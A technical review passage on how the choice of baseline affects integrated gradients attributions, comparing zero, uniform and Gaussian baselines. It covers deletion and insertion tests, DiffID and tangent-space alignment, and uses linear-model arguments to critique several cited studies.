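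A benchmark with known answers could settle some of these questions, but those answers may depend on a base-point. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared attribution methods, but not base-points, on three artificial 20-column tables in which only five or six columns affected the label. With the training mean as the base-point, integrated gradients gave between 25% and 53% of its credit to the irrelevant columns. Some of this credit may be accurate, because the networks fitted even the random errors in the training labels and may have used irrelevant columns to do so.

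For the linear table, the correct attribution of a column is the absolute value of its weight times the difference between its value and the column's mean, rescaled so that the attributions sum to 1. This formula uses the average row as its base-point, so integrated gradients from any other base-point would score lower on this benchmark even if it described the network perfectly.

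## What image experiments show about the three base-points

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a photograph, so image experiments have to judge base-points indirectly. Most use deletion tests, on which uniform noise does well. It does badly on a different kind of test, which measures how well an attribution map matches the ways real images vary.

### Deletion tests on ImageNet

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares the common base-points on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception V4 labels correctly. Each map used 500 samples. The test replaced a growing share of the highest-ranked pixels, either with the mean or with pixels from a heavily blurred copy, and tracked the raw score of the correct label. A random ranking served as the control.

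Uniform noise and training images did better than most of the other base-points. A blurred base-point did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring. The article does not list the Gaussian base-point among the successes, but the experiments used only σ = 1, so the result may not hold at other noise levels.

This order differs from the visual impression. For four example photographs, the article describes the maps from training images, Gaussian noise and blur as reasonable, but does not include uniform noise among them.

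Removing scattered pixels has the weakness that each removed pixel's value can mostly be guessed from its neighbours. The article therefore also tried removing a whole box centred on the map's centre of mass (the average position of its credit). All the base-points did about equally well on this version, and only slightly better than a map of random noise, so it is hardly any use for comparing them. The article attributes this result to the object usually being in the middle of the photograph, where random noise also has its centre of mass. We add that a thin scatter of credit over the whole picture pulls any map's centre of mass towards the middle, even if the brightest pixels are on a bird in the corner.

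The article gives several reasons to doubt its own results. A constant base-point needs fewer samples than an average over random ones, so using 500 samples for each does not make the maps equally accurate. As with tables, replacing values may also lower the score just by making the input strange. The article adds that integrated gradients evaluates the network on unusual images too, so anyone who rejects the test for this reason would have to question the method as well. Finally, the uniform base-point might have done even better if the test had filled the gaps with uniform noise.

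### A deletion test needs its own definition of absence

The main problem with deletion tests is that deleting a pixel means replacing it with some value, and choosing that value is the same decision as choosing a base-point.

For the two-pixel edge detector f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁) · x₂ at the input (0, 1), a black or white base-point gives the best pixel ranking only if the test turns deleted pixels the same colour. If the test turns them black, deleting the bright pixel drops the output from 1 to 0, while deleting the dark pixel changes nothing. The best ranking therefore puts the bright pixel first, as the map from a black base-point does. If the test turns deleted pixels white, only deleting the dark pixel changes the output, so the best ranking is the one from a white base-point.

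For a linear model f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + c, this holds exactly. Let bᵢ be the value that replaces pixel i. Deleting the pixel lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

The output falls fastest if the test first deletes the pixels with the largest values of this expression, which is also the attribution that integrated gradients gives pixel i from the base-point b. So whatever fill-in value the test uses, no ranking can lower the output faster than the one from the base-point with that value.

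This may explain part of the ImageNet result. In a linear model, uniform base-points average out to a mid-grey image and training images to their mean, which for ImageNet is close to mid-grey. A test that replaces pixels with the mean therefore favours both uniform noise and training images over black. This is only a plausible guess, because Inception is far from linear, and it does not explain as easily why both base-points also did well when the test removed pixels by blurring. Their results on the blurring test are therefore better evidence for them than their results on the mean test.

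The maximum-entropy base-point had a similar advantage in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, where the deletion test used it as the fill-in.

### How far the rankings move

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of fill-in affects the deletion test's ranking of attribution methods. It tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using fill-ins that included black, the mean, the median, random noise, shuffled pixels and versions of the image that keep only some of its frequencies. The ranking changed substantially from one fill-in to the next. It was just as unstable on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

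The study compares attribution methods, not base-points. It ran integrated gradients with the Xplique library's default settings, which use a zero base-point. But if the choice of fill-in can change the ranking of methods as different as these, it can presumably also change the ranking of versions of integrated gradients that differ only in their base-point.

Picard and colleagues also trace the instability to linear models. They prove that when the test replaces deleted pixels with zeros, integrated gradients and input × gradient give the best possible ranking. This is the case b = 0 of the formula above. For a test that adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel instead of replacing it, they conclude that the plain gradient gives the best ranking.

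That second conclusion appears to have the wrong sign. The noise adds ½ to the pixel on average, which raises the output if the pixel's weight is positive. Deleting the pixels with the largest weights first would therefore make the output rise as fast as possible, so the best ranking starts with the most negative weights. It is still true that in general no map can come first in both tests, because the best order depends on wᵢxᵢ in one and on wᵢ alone in the other.

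Insertion tests, which start from an image made entirely of fill-in, gave much more stable rankings on the ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring. At each step, they used the network's internal features to measure how far the image was from the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was off-distribution, while most of the deletion score came from steps where it was still fairly normal. They argue that a map scores well on insertion mainly by quickly making a very strange image look familiar, which has little to do with the fill-in and perhaps little to do with the explanation. The advantage that Yang and colleagues found for local base-points was also mostly on insertion, so some of the same caution applies.

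### A fill-in that is empty for the network

Picard and colleagues want a fill-in that removes information without producing strange images, but none of the usual ones did both. Fill-ins that removed information better moved the image further from the training data. Most also carried information for the network, which confidently predicted a label for an image made only of fill-in.

Picard and colleagues argue that the fill-in for a deleted region should not depend on the photograph, and so object to using a generative model to paint over the region realistically. They give the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test deletes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with more snow, because the rest of the photograph suggests a dog in a snowy landscape. The evidence stays in the picture, and the test wrongly indicates that the snow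 did not matter.

Their own proposal is to search for an image that the network itself treats as empty:

1. Fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset, so that the image has roughly the mix of coarse and fine detail that photographs have.
2. Start with some arrangement of those frequencies, and compute the activity of the network's second-to-last layer.
3. Adjust the arrangement, by gradient descent, until that activity is as close to zero as possible.
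4. Use the resulting image to fill in deleted pixels for every photograph.

If the activity reaches zero, the last layer receives no information about the image, and only its bias terms determine the scores. The resulting images differed greatly between networks, which supports the view that what counts as an empty image depends on the network. They also removed more information than the usual fill-ins while staying closer to the training data.

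Much of that improvement follows from how the search works, though. Picard and colleagues measure how well a fill-in removes information by how small the scores become, and the search makes them small by suppressing activity in the layer that produces them. They measure an image's strangeness by its distance, in the network's features, from the nearest training image. As they note, for an image that produces no activity, this distance equals the size of the weakest training image's activity. The search may also miss the best image, because the problem has many local solutions.

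The proposal does not remove the circularity either. Anyone could use the same image as a base-point, which would then score best in the test on a linear model. A fairer comparison would test every base-point with every fill-in and check whether any base-point does well with all of them, including fill-ins unlike itself. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* leaves such a comparison to future work.

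Another option, called remove and retrain, is to delete the pixels from the training images as well and train a new network, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. As in the particle-physics study, the new network may not rely on the same features as the original. If two features carry the same information and the original network used only the first, a correct map will rank the first highest, but deleting it does little harm after retraining because the new network can use the second.

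### Insertion minus deletion

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (May 2026) reports a more recent comparison. The paper is mainly about a new path, but it also tests plain integrated gradients from several base-points on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet18. The measure is DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Base-point | DiffID |
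|---|---|
| Zero | 0.156 |
| Mean colour | 0.272 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 |

None of these scores comes from a random-noise base-point, and the blurred copy is not a Gaussian base-point. The zero image was probably black. If it had been a tensor of zeros after standardising, it would have been the mean colour and should have had the same score as the mean-colour image.

The gap between black and the other two base-points is large relative to the improvement from the paper's new path, which scored 0.342 from a black base-point in the main experiment on the same network. If the two sets of images are comparable, plain integrated gradients gets about four-fifths of that improvement by starting from a blurred copy. This makes the paper's comparison of paths harder to interpret, because some methods started from black and others from blurred or adversarial images. Blur Integrated Gradients, for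 example, scored 0.312, barely more than plain integrated gradients did from a blurred copy.

The paper uses DiffID because subtracting one score from the other is supposed to cancel the bias that comes from altering the image. In a linear model it does not. After k pixels, the deletion curve stands at f(x) minus the sum of the top k values of wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), and the insertion curve stands at f(b) plus the same sum. The difference is

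f(b) − f(x) + 2 × Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

where the sum runs over the top k pixels. The fill-in b is still there, and its effect on the ranking has doubled. Picard and colleagues tested the same difference under another name, with ten fill-ins and twelve attribution methods, and found it about as unstable as deletion and insertion alone. They suggest that an earlier study found it stable because that study used only fill-ins that remove little information.

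In the table, the black base-point did much worse than the alternatives under one measure. We would need to repeat the comparison with a black fill-in to know how much of the difference comes from the maps.

### Tangent-space alignment

The second kind of test uses no fill-ins. Real images are a tiny part of all possible images, and researchers often picture them as a curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all pixel values. Some small changes to an image, such as making the stroke of a digit slightly thicker, stay on the surface, while others, such as adding static, leave it. The directions that stay on the surface make up the tangent space at that image.

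Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that an attribution map is more meaningful the more of it lies in the tangent space. To measure this for MNIST digits of 32 × 32 pixels, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each digit to ten numbers and expands those back into an image. Changing each of the ten numbers slightly changes the image in a particular way, and these ten changes span the tangent space. They then project the map E onto that space and compute

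‖proj E‖ / ‖E‖

The result is 1 if the map lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it.

Bordt and colleagues found that the part of a map inside the tangent space usually had a recognisable structure, while the rest looked like scattered spots. For one image of a 3, the part inside the tangent space gave negative credit to the places where extra ink would have completed an 8. Integrated gradients was better aligned with the tangent space than the plain gradient was on all six datasets tested. People in a user study also judged the parts inside the tangent space to be more structured than those outside it.

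They caution that structure is not enough, because a direction can lie in the tangent space and be unrelated to the prediction. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows how human judgement can go wrong here. It altered MNIST so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, and trained a network to over 99% accuracy. A simple edge detector produced convincing maps that traced the digits, but the network relied heavily on the corner.

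### The three base-points compared

Simpson and colleagues applied this idea to base-points. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR10 and FER2013 (faces with different expressions), each with a small convolutional classifier. The tangent space had 10 dimensions for the first two datasets and 144 for the others.

The uniform base-point gave the least aligned maps. The Gaussian base-point was the best of the standard choices on CIFAR10 and FER2013. On Fashion-MNIST, the zero base-point did about as well as the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and input × gradient.

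On CIFAR10, all the standard base-points fell well below a line that marks the expected value for a random map. If this were right, the maps would be less related to real images than pure noise. But the line may be in the wrong place. Bordt and colleagues divide lengths, while the formula in Simpson and colleagues' paper divides squared lengths:

μ = ‖proj E‖² / ‖E‖²

For a random map in d dimensions, the squared length is on average spread equally over d perpendicular directions. If n of these lie in the tangent space, the expected value of μ is n/d. The paper instead uses √(n/d) as its threshold, which is correct only for the ratio of unsquared lengths. For CIFAR10, with 3,072 colour values per image, n/d is 0.047 and √(n/d) is 0.217. A map with a μ of 0.1 would therefore be at about twice the expected value for a random map, but at less than half the paper's threshold.

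The paper's formula is not enough to establish which ratio the plots show, because Simpson and colleagues took their code from Bordt and colleagues and may have plotted ratios without squares. The example maps provide some evidence. The table lists the printed value for one image from each of three datasets, with both versions of the chance level. The chance levels are based on assumed image sizes of 32 × 32 pixels for the first two datasets and 48 × 48 for the faces.

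| Base-point | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | FER2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.243 | 0.162 | 0.057 |
| Uniform | 0.181 | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| Gaussian | 0.128 | 0.130 | 0.049 |
| Chance, n/d | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| Chance, √(n/d) | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.250 |

The values for the face are much more plausible as squared ratios, which would put them close to chance. If they were not squared, the share of squared length in the tangent space would be below 0.006 for all three base-points, less than a tenth of what a random map achieves, and it is hard to see what would push a map that far from the tangent space. Bordt and colleagues also found integrated gradients well above chance on CIFAR10. The line for a random map is therefore probably too high, and the finding that standard base-points do worse than random on CIFAR10 is unreliable.

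Squaring the ratios does not change which of two maps has the higher ratio, so the order of the base-points stays the same. That order holds for whole distributions, but single images can differ. In the table, for example, uniform noise is better aligned than Gaussian noise on both the digit and the face.

### Why random base-points align poorly

For a Gaussian base-point with a small σ, the attribution of pixel i is roughly its gradient gᵢ times an independent random number with mean zero. Let pᵢ be the value of μ for a map that credits only pixel i. The random numbers make the contributions of different pixels cancel on average, and the expected squared length in the tangent space, as a share of the expected total, comes to

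Σ pᵢgᵢ² / Σ gᵢ²

This is a weighted average of the pᵢ, whose unweighted average over all pixels is exactly n/d. A single draw can therefore be much better aligned than chance only if the network's largest gradients fall on pixels that vary a lot in the data. Even a gradient that lies entirely in the tangent space loses most of its alignment when noise randomly flips its signs pixel by pixel.

Uniform noise also scrambles the map, but less completely, because the difference between a black pixel and its base-point value always has the same sign. The scrambling alone does not explain why uniform noise came last. A possible reason is that a path from uniform noise, unlike one from a mildly noisy copy, passes through very noisy images, where the gradients may be less related to real images.

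Zero has an unexpected advantage on MNIST. Pixels near the edge of the picture are black in nearly every digit, so they hardly appear in the tangent space. The main objection to a black base-point is that it gives black pixels no credit, but on this test that can improve its score, because it keeps the attribution map close to the tangent space whatever the network does near the edge.

### Base-points optimised for alignment

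Simpson and colleagues then propose choosing the base-point for alignment. For each image, they start from an initial base-point, compute the part of the map outside the tangent space, and adjust the base-point by gradient descent to minimize the length of that part. The three example maps reached alignment values of 0.945, 0.918 and 0.954, far above those from any standard base-point.

The search optimises the quantity that the test measures, so a large improvement is unsurprising. The search also has a lot of freedom, since it can vary all 1,024 pixels of an MNIST digit, and perfect alignment imposes 1,014 conditions, one for each direction outside the tangent space.

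A linear network shows how little a high score need mean. The map from a base-point x′ is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Pick any map t at all, and if no weight is zero, the base-point

x′ᵢ = xᵢ − tᵢ/wᵢ

produces exactly that map. If t lies in the tangent space, the alignment is perfect, even though the user chose the map without consulting the network. If no pixel is fully black or white, scaling t down far enough brings the base-point within the valid range without changing the alignment. At a black or white pixel, the range allows only one sign of credit, so the choice of t is narrower.

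A weakness of the search is that it can reduce the part of the map outside the tangent space just by moving the base-point towards the input, which shrinks the whole map. Simpson and colleagues exclude the input itself, where every attribution is zero, but not points very close to it. Attributions from such a base-point account for almost none of the prediction, as with a Gaussian base-point with a tiny σ. The paper does not report the network's output at the optimised base-points, which would show whether this happened.

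The accompanying theory is also weaker than it appears. One theorem gives conditions under which a base-point is supposed to produce a perfectly aligned map, but they only ensure that small adjustments to the base-point no longer reduce the part of the map outside the tangent space. Even at its smallest, that part can be greater than zero.

### Why uniform noise can pass one test and fail the other

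The two experiments examined different maps. The ImageNet experiment averaged 500 samples for each map, which removes most of the random signs and distances, whereas Simpson and colleagues define the uniform base-point as a single draw. The experiments also used different networks, datasets and image sizes.

A deletion test and an alignment measure could give different results even on identical maps, because deletion uses only the order of the pixels and the network's output, while alignment uses the pattern of the map and not the output. Similarly, Goh and colleagues' extra uniform base-points made the maps smoother but hardly changed the deletion score.

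The network f(x) = x₁ from earlier uses only the left of two neighbouring pixels that are always equal in the training data. The tangent space contains only the direction in which both pixels change together. At the input (0.8, 0.8), integrated gradients from zero gives the map (0.8, 0), which describes the network correctly. Half of its squared length lies in the tangent space, so μ is 0.5. The map (0.4, 0.4) has a perfect μ of 1, although it gives half the credit to the right pixel, which the network ignores. A deletion test with a black fill-in favours the first map, because that map ranks the left pixel first and deleting this pixel brings the output to 0 at once. The second map ranks the pixels equally, so the test may start with the right pixel and leave the output at 0.8.
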